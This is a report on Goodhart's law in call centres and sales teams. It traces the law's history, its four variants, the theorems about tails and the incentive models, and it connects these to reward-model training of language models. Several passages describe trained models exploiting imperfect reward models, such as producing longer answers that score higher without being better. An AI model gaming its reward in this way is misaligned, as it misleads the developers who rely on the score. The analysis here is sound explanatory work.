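# Goodhart's law in call centres and sales teams, and what it shows about trained AI systems

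## Where Goodhart's law comes from, and how call centres, sales teams and AI training use measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people or systems are rewarded for raising it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. He made the original remark, half as a joke, about the money supply at a conference in 1975. Writers on schools, hospitals, scientific publishing and machine learning have since applied the law to their own fields, mostly in wording that is not his.

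Call centres and sales teams are natural places to look for Goodhart's law because their managers rely on counts. A call centre handles more calls than any manager can listen to, so managers go by what the phone system records, such as how long calls last and how quickly someone picks up. Sales managers go by deals closed and calls made. Both often tie pay to these numbers. AI training seems similar, in that developers score a model's answers and adjust the model until the scores go up. How far experience with staff is a guide to trained models depends on what the measure counts, who does the counting, and what happens when someone tries to improve the number.

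In this report, the *goal* is what the organisation or developer wants, such as getting a customer's broadband working again, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of the goal to judge, reward or select, and a *target* is a level of the proxy tied to pay, praise or punishment. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways one knows do not serve the goal.

### The 1975 remark

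In the late 1960s the Bank of England wanted to know whether it could predict the demand for money, which is how much money households and firms choose to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. If that relationship is stable, a central bank can calculate the quantity of money that fits the income growth it wants, then aim for that quantity by moving interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank gave him the job of estimating the relationship for Britain. He found it quite stable, both for M1, a narrow definition of money, and for £M3, a broader one that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge, and used his result as one argument for scrapping the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force more or less continuously since 1939.

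The new regime began in 1971. The equation for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, though the equation for M1 kept working. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of rules itself, though critics blamed loose policy. Banks could now compete for deposits, and they raised the interest they offered so much that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money straight back. Such loans increase £M3 without financing any spending.

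Goodhart was intrigued that other countries had the same trouble, and that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. He presented this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, where he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The paper, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), describes Britain's experience with the 1971 system as troublesome and at times unhappy.

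The evidence was better than a hunch because it compared the chosen measures with others. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed any equation about money, but they do not obviously explain why the chosen measures did worse than the rest. The way countries chose their measures explains part of the pattern. In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record up to then. Some of that stability was luck, so the chosen measure would probably have done a little worse afterwards even with no pressure on it. That would bring it closer to the average but would not make it the worst. In the same entry, Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

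Later retellings of the British episode tend to omit two facts. First, nobody was gaming the measure. The banks were competing for business under new rules, and £M3 grew rapidly as a by-product. Second, £M3 did not become useless. Its surge and later slowdown came before the surge and slowdown in inflation, which persuaded most British monetarists (economists who held that the money supply drives prices) that it was the right measure to watch after all. Although one relationship had collapsed, the arguably more important one between £M3 and later inflation looked as strong as ever.

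### "When a measure becomes a target"

The popular version of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from accounting and anthropology. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, opens by stating the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He presents it as the inevitable corollary of accountability, which he regards as a modern invention. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up Hoskin's chapter in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities that began as a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge. Her article contains the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

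Goodhart says in his encyclopedia entry that Strathern restated the same concept. That seems too generous. His 1975 sentence concerns a correlation between two things, money and incomes, and predicts that it will tend to fail when a government uses one to control the other. In Hoskin's and Strathern's hands the law covers any measure with a target attached, the second variable has gone, and so has "tend to". (Goodhart dropped it too. When he quoted himself in the 1997 memoir, the regularity simply "will collapse".)

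Strathern's sentence comes from a passage about examinations, which *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes at length. Her next point is that the more people come to expect good results, the less the results separate one candidate from another. If a school coaches every pupil to an A, the A no longer identifies the best pupils, though the pupils may still have learned a great deal. Kay (2012) gives a similar reading in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, writing that a measure adopted as a target loses the information content that made it seem relevant.

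So a measure can stop being informative without the goal suffering, and a little mathematics shows how. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They represent optimisation by looking only at cases where M exceeds some cut-off m, and then raising the cut-off. Suppose that G and ξ both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, independently of each other, with variances of 4 and 1. Over the whole population the proxy and the goal have a correlation of about 0.89. Among the cases above a high cut-off, their formulas put the average value of the goal at about 0.8m, so it keeps rising as m rises. The correlation within that group, however, is about 4.5/m, which shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. In sales terms: among the people with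 the very best figures, the figures no longer show who is best, yet as a group they are still better than everyone else.

The result is much worse if the discrepancy is prone to extreme values and is largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy then mostly selects for a large discrepancy, and the average goal falls towards the lowest value it can take. Anyone studying a call-centre bonus therefore needs to check separately whether the figure still tracks good service and whether customers are better or worse off than before.

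Much writing on the law conflates these, along with the names. Writers often quote Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's, as in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on AI training. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants and remark that people have used the term so broadly that it may have become ambiguous.

### Older and neighbouring ideas

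The thought that measures go wrong under pressure is older than 1975, and several people seem to have reached it separately.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a slow version of Goodhart's law in 1940, in "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". Officials start by following rules because the rules serve a purpose. After years of training and discipline, they follow the rules for their own sake, even where the purpose suffers. Merton called this the displacement of goals. The officials in his account aren't cheating, and the rules need not involve a number. Management researchers now call the numerical equivalent *surrogation*, in which a manager comes to treat the satisfaction score as if it were satisfaction.

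V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" drew on Peter Blau's study of a public employment office, where managers judged interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers held many interviews but spent too little time finding people jobs. Ridgway also saw problems with using several measures or combining them into one, because staff then have to trade one measure off against another.

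Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" came out in the same year as Goodhart's remark. Kerr blames whoever designs the reward, and sees the employees as responding sensibly to it. If a university hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their publications, it has chosen the wrong measure from the start, because publications never measured teaching. A manager can fix this problem by choosing a better measure, but under Goodhart's law a good measure can decay, and the new one may too.

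Goodhart's law is most closely related to the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists estimate how people behave from data gathered under one policy. But people behave partly in response to the policy, so the estimates may no longer hold when it changes. Goodhart grants that his law contains the core of this idea and that Lucas had the deeper analysis. He thinks the law is somewhat more general, though, because the authorities respond to the target too. Once they announce a target, they want to be seen to hit it, and they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. This matters on a sales floor, where a supervisor's bonus can depend on the team's figures.

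Campbell's law comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence doesn't include this second claim, about damage to the process. In Campbell's example, test scores may be a good indicator when teachers teach normally, but making scores the goal of teaching stops them from showing what pupils know and also makes the teaching worse. Campbell also treats the effect as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence from workplaces better than a rule that measures are either good or ruined.

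Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. Jeff Rodamar made that case in 2018, pointing to versions of Campbell's idea from 1969, and Jerome Ravetz discussed the gaming of measures in a 1971 book. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) count Merton among the forerunners in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which looks for one mechanism behind the whole family of such laws. Who came first depends mostly on which claim is meant. Goodhart made his narrow claim about statistical relationships under policy control a year before Lucas's paper was published. Campbell was earlier than Goodhart in arguing that rewarding a number makes it a worse measure, and Ridgway was earlier than both. The famous wording comes from Hoskin and Strathern. Goodhart finds it slightly odd that his public reputation should rest on a minor footnote.

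### What call centres and sales teams measure

Managers in service and sales base most of their targets on six measures. Who supplies the number varies a good deal between measures, and this affects how easily someone can manipulate it.

| Measure | What it is | Goal it stands for | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average handling time | Mean time a worker spends on a call, including follow-up work | Good service without wasted labour | The phone system, though the worker usually signals when follow-up work is over |
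| Service level | Share of calls that staff answer within a stated time, such as 80% in 20 seconds | Short waits | The phone system, under rules that managers set for callers who hang up |
| First-call resolution | Share of customer problems counted as solved in one contact | Problems that stay solved | The worker, a customer survey, or software that looks for repeat calls |
| Net promoter score | Survey score built on how likely customers are to recommend the company | Satisfied, loyal customers | Those customers who reply |
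| Sales quota | Amount a salesperson must sell in a month, quarter or year | Profitable business that lasts | The order system, often from the salesperson's own entries |
| Activity metric | Count of what sales staff do, such as calls made or meetings booked | Effort that leads to later sales | The salesperson, or dialling software |

Managers like to measure handling time because labour is the main cost of a call centre. A centre that takes 1,000 calls a day at six minutes each needs 100 hours of work. Cutting the average to five and a half minutes saves a little over eight hours, or about one full-time worker. But if the hurry leaves some problems unsolved and 91 customers ring back, the whole saving is lost, assuming those calls also take five and a half minutes. The average still shows the full improvement because repeat calls count the same as new ones. This is the main reason to track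 first-call resolution alongside handling time.

First-call resolution is hard to measure because someone or something has to decide whether the problem was solved. Workers who record this themselves at the end of the call have an interest in marking it solved. Software that counts a problem as solved when the customer does not call again within, say, a week will also count customers who gave up or switched to a competitor.

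Service level, the percentage of calls answered within a set time, can also be manipulated, though this seems harder because the phone system does the timing. Under a 20-second standard, a call that has waited 21 seconds has already failed, so answering it next doesn't improve the figure. A centre that cared only about the percentage would leave that caller waiting and answer the newest one.

The net promoter score also has sharp cutoffs. Customers say how likely they are to recommend the company, from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 0 to 6 are "detractors", and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Moving a customer from 8 to 9 therefore raises the score, while moving one from 1 to 6 leaves it unchanged, even though the second customer's opinion has improved much more. The ratings are harder for staff to invent because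 they come from customers, but staff may still have some say over who receives the survey and can ask customers for a high mark.

A sales quota is a target in the strict sense, a level of sales on which commission, a bonus or the salesperson's job depends. Sales are close to what the company wants but not identical to it, since a sale can carry too deep a discount or go to a customer who cancels. An activity metric, such as the number of calls or meetings, is much further from what the company wants. Managers use it because sales results arrive late and depend heavily on luck, while calls and meetings happen every day and are within the salesperson's control. That control also makes the number easy to raise, since a salesperson who needs fifty calls by Friday can nearly always make them. Ridgway's employment interviewers were also working to an activity metric.

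### How developers train a model on a reward

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions, which together determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. In training on a reward, the model produces one or more answers to a request, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then shifts the adjustable values slightly, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The developers repeat this over a great many requests. For some tasks the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether software the model wrote passes its tests. Whatever the source of the score, training pushes the model only towards higher scores, and not towards anything else the developers had in mind. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem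 for AI* (2020) connects this directly to Strathern's sentence, describing deep learning, the method behind these models, as by definition a process in which a measure is the target.

Much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or a clear explanation, can't be checked mechanically, and no company can pay people to grade every answer that training produces. Developers therefore often build a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict human judgements. They show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the reward model until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. Usually, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a one-point gap means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring one. The developers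 then use these scores as the reward for training the original model. A reward model is a proxy for people's judgements, which are themselves a proxy for what the developers want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike any that people compared. *Elephant in the Room* found in experiments that better reward models can lead to better trained models, but it also warns that pushing too hard on an imperfect reward model's score may make the trained model worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

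## Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Goodhart's law covers failures that have different causes and need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their simplest setting, called selection, a manager keeps only the cases that score above a cut-off, such as by promoting the ten people with the shortest calls. Selection doesn't change the cases themselves. A manager can also intervene by changing the work to raise the score, such as by ordering everybody to finish calls within four minutes.

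Garrabrant first proposed the four variants in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each with height as a proxy for basketball skill. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller has cause and effect backwards (causal). Players who hope to turn professional might lie about their height (adversarial).

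### Regressional: luck in the score

Suppose a call centre ranks its staff by first-call resolution. In the formula M = G + ξ, M is a worker's rate in a given month, G is skill, which the manager wants to know, and ξ is luck, such as an easy run of callers. All three are in percentage points above or below the average. Manheim and Garrabrant take ξ to be normally distributed noise. Suppose skill is also normally distributed, with the same variance as luck and independent of it.

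Now take everyone who scored 10 points above average. For each of them G + ξ = 10, so the group's average skill and average luck must add up to 10. Skill and luck have identical distributions, and the total gives no hint of which contributed more, so the two averages must be equal. Each is 5. A worker who scores 10 points above average is therefore expected to be only 5 points better than average. With unequal variances, the expected skill is

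M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

so if luck varies three times as much as skill, a 10-point lead is worth 2.5 points.

Luck doesn't carry over from one month to the next, so next month this group will score about 5 points above average. A manager who gave them a bonus will see their scores fall. For the same reason, workers who scored 10 points below average will rise to about 5 below, and a manager who told them off may take credit for the improvement.

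The top scorers are still the best people to pick, but it is a mistake to expect them to be as good as their scores. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends correcting each score for how much skill usually varies. Suppose skill rarely strays more than 2 or 3 points from average, but faulty software adds or subtracts 10 points at random. A worker who scores 9 below average is then almost certainly 1 point above it. This correction needs good estimates of how much skill and error each vary, which a manager may not have. A simpler method is to pick people on one month's figures and use the next month's to judge how good they are.

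Calling any of this Goodhart's law is a stretch, because the 10-point lead in score meant a 5-point lead in skill both before and after anyone set a target. Manheim and Garrabrant include the regressional variant because it affects every inexact measure, and because selection makes the gap between score and skill largest among the people the manager picks.

### Extremal: calls cut to seconds

Within the ordinary range of call lengths, a shorter call can be a better one. A worker who knows the system finds the answer in four minutes, while one who doesn't keeps the customer on hold for ten. Suppose satisfaction averages 60 out of 100 for ten-minute calls and rises by 4 points for each minute saved, so that four-minute calls average 84. A manager who extends this trend to a 20-second call would predict a score of almost 99. But the trend comes from calls of four minutes or more, and 20 seconds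 is barely enough time to take the customer's name.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, the true relationship is a curve, and the manager has fitted a straight line that is accurate enough over the range of the data. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some point a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

If a call centre scores staff on speed, a higher score can go with much worse service once staff work so fast that they start leaving problems unsolved.

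Managers have strong reasons to push for very short calls. Gans et al. (2014) report that managers of large call centres consider one second on the average call to be worth something like millions of dollars a year. But very short calls seem to differ in kind from the rest. Brown et al. (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, studied a bank's records, where the median call in November and December lasted 124 seconds. In the earlier months, they had to set aside a cluster of very short calls before the rest followed a regular pattern.

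Demski and Garrabrant worry that this variant may give no warning while pressure is weak. One remedy they discuss is to stop short of the best-scoring option. Suppose a centre's ordinary ways of handling calls score, on average, 1 point better than they deserve. If the manager picks at random from the top-scoring 10%, the expected overestimate is at most 10 points, because in the worst case all the error is in that tenth. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 points, which gives no protection on a 100-point scale.

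### Causal: short calls and easy problems

Calls differ in length partly because customers call about different things. In the bank's records, calls from potential customers averaged 115 seconds, and calls for help with its internet service averaged 401. If easy problems lead to both short calls and happy customers, short calls will be correlated with happy customers even when length has no effect on satisfaction.

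Suppose half the calls are easy, last three minutes and leave 90% of customers satisfied. The other half are hard, last nine minutes and leave 50% satisfied. Calls then average six minutes, and 70% of all customers are satisfied. If the manager starts cutting off every call at three minutes, the average handling time halves, but the hard problems don't get any easier. Satisfaction stays at 70% at best, and it falls if the extra six minutes were helping customers.

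A manager who only searched the recordings for short calls would still find that 90% of those customers were satisfied. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this as a test for the causal variant, since the problem disappears if one only selects cases with a good score and does nothing to produce them. But selection can fail too. If the phone system sends all the easy calls to one team, call length within that team doesn't predict satisfaction, because the difficulty of the calls, which linked the two, no longer varies.

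Better knowledge does not always prevent causal failures. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who has an accurate model of the wind and builds so many windmills that they change the wind. They also include the crudest intervention, altering the measure directly, as when a supervisor edits the call log. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a causal failure in AI, in which a reward model gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

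### Adversarial: transferring the hard calls

The first three variants can occur even if staff don't respond to the measure. Now suppose the centre pays a bonus for low handling time, and a worker gets five easy calls that take three minutes each and five hard ones that take nine. Handling them all takes 60 minutes, an average of six per call. If the worker instead transfers each hard call after one minute, the ten calls take 20 minutes and the average falls to two. Colleagues must still spend nine minutes on each hard call, so the company now spends 65 minutes on the same work.

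Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that they treat as doubtful, in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their notation, the incentive adds the manager's measure to whatever the worker already wanted:

new aim = old aim + M.

The worker then looks for something that affects M but that the manager had assumed was constant, such as how often staff transfer calls. Workers who can see who is waiting can also change M just by taking the easy callers and leaving the rest in the queue.

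A measure and a goal can diverge even without an incentive. Suppose a team leader knows that head office promotes the people with the best figures, so she sends easy calls to her friends. Head office is then partly selecting for friendship with her when it thinks it is selecting for skill. Manheim and Garrabrant link this form to Campbell's law. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from staff, which might work for a promotion but not for a bonus, since a bonus can't motivate people who don't know what earns it.

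Regressional and extremal failures can happen whenever someone selects on a measure, even if the staff don't know the measure exists. Causal failures need an intervention, which the manager can make alone. Only the adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims, and even that party may understand very little. For example, a worker might notice only that weeks with many transfers end in better reviews. Demski and Garrabrant go further and argue that any search through a rich enough set of possibilities will find some that exploit the measure.

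The adversarial variant is therefore broader than gaming, which requires knowing that one's actions will not serve the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind the original law. But the British banks of the early 1970s were not gaming £M3, and they fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition only because it requires different goals but no intention to deceive.

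Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimisation pressure increases, the variants tend to appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. I don't expect that order in a call centre, where a new employee can learn in the first week to improve their figures by transferring calls.

### Tails, and when more selection does harm

The four variants describe how a proxy and a goal diverge, but not how much harm this does. Several mathematicians have studied what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy gets stricter. The outcome depends largely on the *tail* of ξ, meaning how quickly its extreme values become rare.

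A normal distribution has a light tail. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is practically zero. A power law has a heavy tail. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for example, luck exceeds 5 with a chance of 1 in 125 and 10 with a chance of 1 in 1,000. When the tail is heavy, a very high total usually comes from one enormous value. In this example, the chance of two separate values above 5 is 1 in 15,625, so a single value above 10 is far more likely. Under the normal distribution, two values above 5 are more likely than one above 10.

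In a call centre, the enormous value might come from a recording fault. Suppose skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a software fault adds 50 points to one worker's score in every 1,000. If the manager picks everyone who scores at least 10 points above average, about 23 in 24 of those chosen have no fault, and the group's skill averages about 11 points above that of all workers. If the manager requires 40 points instead, almost everyone chosen has the fault, and their skill is close to average. With a much higher bar, the extra 50 points would not be enough to be chosen, but a heavy tail contains faults of every size, including ones large enough to clear that bar.

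In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove results of this kind for several distributions, assuming G and ξ are independent. They call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it does harm. In their strong case, the goal has a limited range and the gap follows a power law. As selection tightens, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be without selection.

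An example with two candidates shows why. One has G = 0, the other has G = 1, and luck follows the 1/x³ rule for both. If the passing score is 4, the weaker candidate needs luck of at least 4 and the better one needs at least 3, which makes the better one about 2.4 times as likely to pass. But under this rule, luck that exceeds some level averages one and a half times that level. The weaker candidate's average passing score is therefore 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the better one's is 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5.5. So among candidates who pass, the weaker ones score higher on average. If the passing score rises to 40, the better candidate is only about 8% more likely to pass, so the manager is choosing almost at random.

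El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from this that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole population, selecting much more strictly than the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and a manager would need a correlation of 0.99995 to take the top 1% safely. These limits depend heavily on how the gap is distributed. If the gap and the goal are both normally distributed, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 is good enough until selection reaches roughly one in fifty billion. If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, stricter selection makes the proxy better, because the correlation among those selected approaches 1. A sales team might be like this if a few people bring in many times more business than everyone else and the order system makes only small errors.

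Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar pair of results. If the gap is independent of the goal and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average value of the goal returns to its ordinary level as the cut-off rises. If the gap is very light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the average value of the goal rises without limit. Scores from the two reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, but they doubt that a reward model's errors are independent of the quality of the answer.

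### What changes when the gap depends on the goal

Independence between the goal and the measure's error is a poor assumption for a call centre. If supervisors give the hardest calls to the best staff, the measure understates how good those staff are. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such dependence in two cases, and define the outcomes by what happens to the goal.

| Form | Average goal as the cut-off rises | A case that produces it |
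|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Goal has a heavy tail, gap has a light one |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the correlation among those selected falls to zero | Goal and gap are both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Goal has a light tail, and an independent gap has a heavy one |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Gap has a heavy tail and is largest where the goal is lowest |

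Other authors use these names differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form requires only a negative correlation between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the law benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi count that case as no Goodhart effect.

Their first case has a normal goal and a normal gap, with variances a and b and covariance c. The covariance is positive if the gap tends to be high where the goal is high, and negative if it tends to be low there. For a high cut-off m, the average goal among those selected is about

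m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the result is 0.8m, as in the earlier example. If c = −1, which might happen when good staff get hard calls, the result is m, so there is no discount for luck. If c = 1, perhaps because good staff get the easy calls, the result falls to about 0.71m.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this only for a goal that varies more than the gap. Suppose instead that the difficulty of the calls varies more than skill does (a = 1, b = 4), and that the best staff get much the hardest work (c = −1.5). The factor is then −0.25, so the people with the highest scores are worse than average. Both distributions have light tails, so light tails alone do not make a proxy safe.

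In the second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1. The gap follows a power law, and its largest values occur where the goal is close to zero. At a cut-off of 10, the average goal among those selected is about 0.01 for one version of the gap and about 0.001 for another with a lighter tail. The lighter tail does more damage here, contrary to the expected pattern, because an extreme gap hardly ever occurs unless the goal is very low, and the lighter the tail, the lower the goal has to be. How the gap depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the gap's tail is.

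### What the theorems assume

Nearly all these results are about a manager selecting from a fixed population, where nobody changes their behaviour in response. The theorems therefore describe regressional and some extremal failures, but not a manager who cuts calls short or a worker who transfers them. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that their settings contain no adversary.

Most of them also describe what happens as the cut-off rises indefinitely. A resolution rate can't exceed 100%, and a company that pays a bonus to the top tenth of its staff is far from that limiting case. Other measures allow more extreme values. For example, a worker who hangs up after ten seconds could record 360 calls an hour.

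The hardest assumption to check is how heavy the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal is. A manager would need to measure the goal separately, at least for a sample of the highest scorers. An ordinary correlation won't show this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, where the measure underestimated how far past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best measured score achieved 986 on the goal, when the best available was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

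A proxy that fails under extreme pressure can still be useful under mild pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that maximises a proxy reward. Unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the goal, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one following a policy chosen with no information about it. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that leads to better outcomes than the present ones if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In a workforce, how much pressure is too much depends on how people respond once their pay is at stake, including how they divide their effort between measured and unmeasured work.

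## Economic models of agents rewarded on a partial measure

Economists study divided effort with principal-agent models. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a salesperson, but can't observe the agent's effort, so it pays for something it can record. In the standard version the agent has one task, and the main drawback of performance pay is risk. Luck affects the record, so a salesperson on commission has an unsteady income and expects extra pay in return. These models didn't explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good records of what their staff produce.

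### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the puzzle by giving the agent several tasks. The worker decides how much effort to put into each. This effort brings the employer a benefit B and costs the worker C in time and tiredness. For a task that the employer can measure, the record is

x = t + ε,

where t is effort and ε is luck with variance σ². The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the commission rate and β is the fixed part. The employer and the worker together gain

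B − C − ½rα²σ²,

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, so the last term is the cost of an unsteady income. The employer looks for the α that makes this total as large as possible, knowing that workers will choose whatever effort suits them.

With a single task, the best rate is

α = B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁),

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort, and C₁₁ is how quickly further effort gets harder for the worker. A noisier measure calls for a lower rate, but the rate never reaches zero.

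Now add a second task that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a teacher who prepares pupils for tests of basic skills and also teaches them to think. The top of the fraction becomes

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂),

where B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and the ratio in brackets is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a unit of effort on speed is worth 1 to a call centre and a unit on care is worth 3, and workers give up half a unit of care for each extra unit of speed. The result is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so ideally the centre would penalise speed. Since anyone can slow down for free to escape a penalty, the best it can do in practice is pay nothing for speed, even if it measures speed perfectly.

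The ratio is negative if the two tasks help each other. Learning the company's software, for example, might make a worker both faster and more accurate. In that case, the centre should pay more for speed than it would if speed were the only task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work for no extra pay, because up to a point they enjoy it. On a fixed price, the builder doesn't mind how those hours are divided and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. With a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder could earn more by spending time on speed instead of detail, and so spends all the hours on speed.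 A fixed price is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

This all-or-nothing response comes from assuming that the builder has no preference between the two kinds of work. A builder who takes some pride in detail would shift effort to the rewarded work only gradually as the bonus grew, and a small bonus might then do more good than harm. The case for a fixed wage also depends on builders doing some careful work without a reward for it, since otherwise a fixed wage wouldn't produce any care either.

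Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on how electronics firms sold their components. The firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, where it was hard to measure what each person sold. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that salespeople also build up customers' goodwill, which nobody can measure, and that an employer can protect this work by keeping commissions low. They also give a second explanation, that an employer can stop its staff selling other manufacturers' products. The finding fits their model but does not test it, because either explanation could account for it and the research did not examine how salespeople spent their time. Company records on bonuses provide a more direct test of divided effort.

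In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that jobs that give workers a lot of room to shift effort between tasks will typically not have explicit performance pay. Call centres that pay bonuses for short calls seem to contradict this. Perhaps their managers think the unmeasured part of the job matters little, or perhaps they have made a mistake. The model can't show which explanation is right, because it describes only the best contract an employer could choose.

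An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, the employer should give one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. A company could put its salespeople on commission and pay a separate team a fixed wage to look after existing customers. Splitting the work doesn't help when the same phone call requires both speed and care, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated.

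### A measure that is right on average

A partial measure can distort effort in ways other than causing neglect of a second task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that pay based on anything other than the employer's real objective will generally give imperfect incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How well the best contract performs depends on how the measure relates to the objective. In Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the worker puts effort into the wrong situations.

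Suppose half of a salesperson's customers are bargain hunters. A unit of effort on one of them adds 2 to recorded sales but only 1 to long-run profit, because bargain hunters soon leave. A unit of effort on any other customer adds 1 to recorded sales and 2 to long-run profit. Both figures average 1.5, so recorded sales are accurate on average. The salesperson can tell the customers apart, but the company can't. Suppose effort e costs the salesperson e²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last.

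Ideally, the salesperson would put 1 unit of effort into each bargain hunter and 2 into each of the other customers, for an average gain of 1.25 per customer after the cost of effort. But at commission rate b, a salesperson who maximizes earnings puts 2b units into each bargain hunter and b into each of the others. The average gain is then 2b − 1.25b², which peaks at 0.8, or 64% of the ideal, when b = 0.8. If each unit of effort on bargain hunters instead added 3 to recorded sales and nothing to profit, and each unit on the others added 3 to profit and nothing to recorded sales, the average effect on recorded sales would still equal the average effect on profit, but the best commission rate would be zero.

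In both models, incentives should be weak when the proxy is poor. Commission moves effort from one task to another in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, while in Baker's it can misdirect effort within a single task. A manager who checks only whether the measure is right on average won't notice this second problem.

### Ten hours for speed and care

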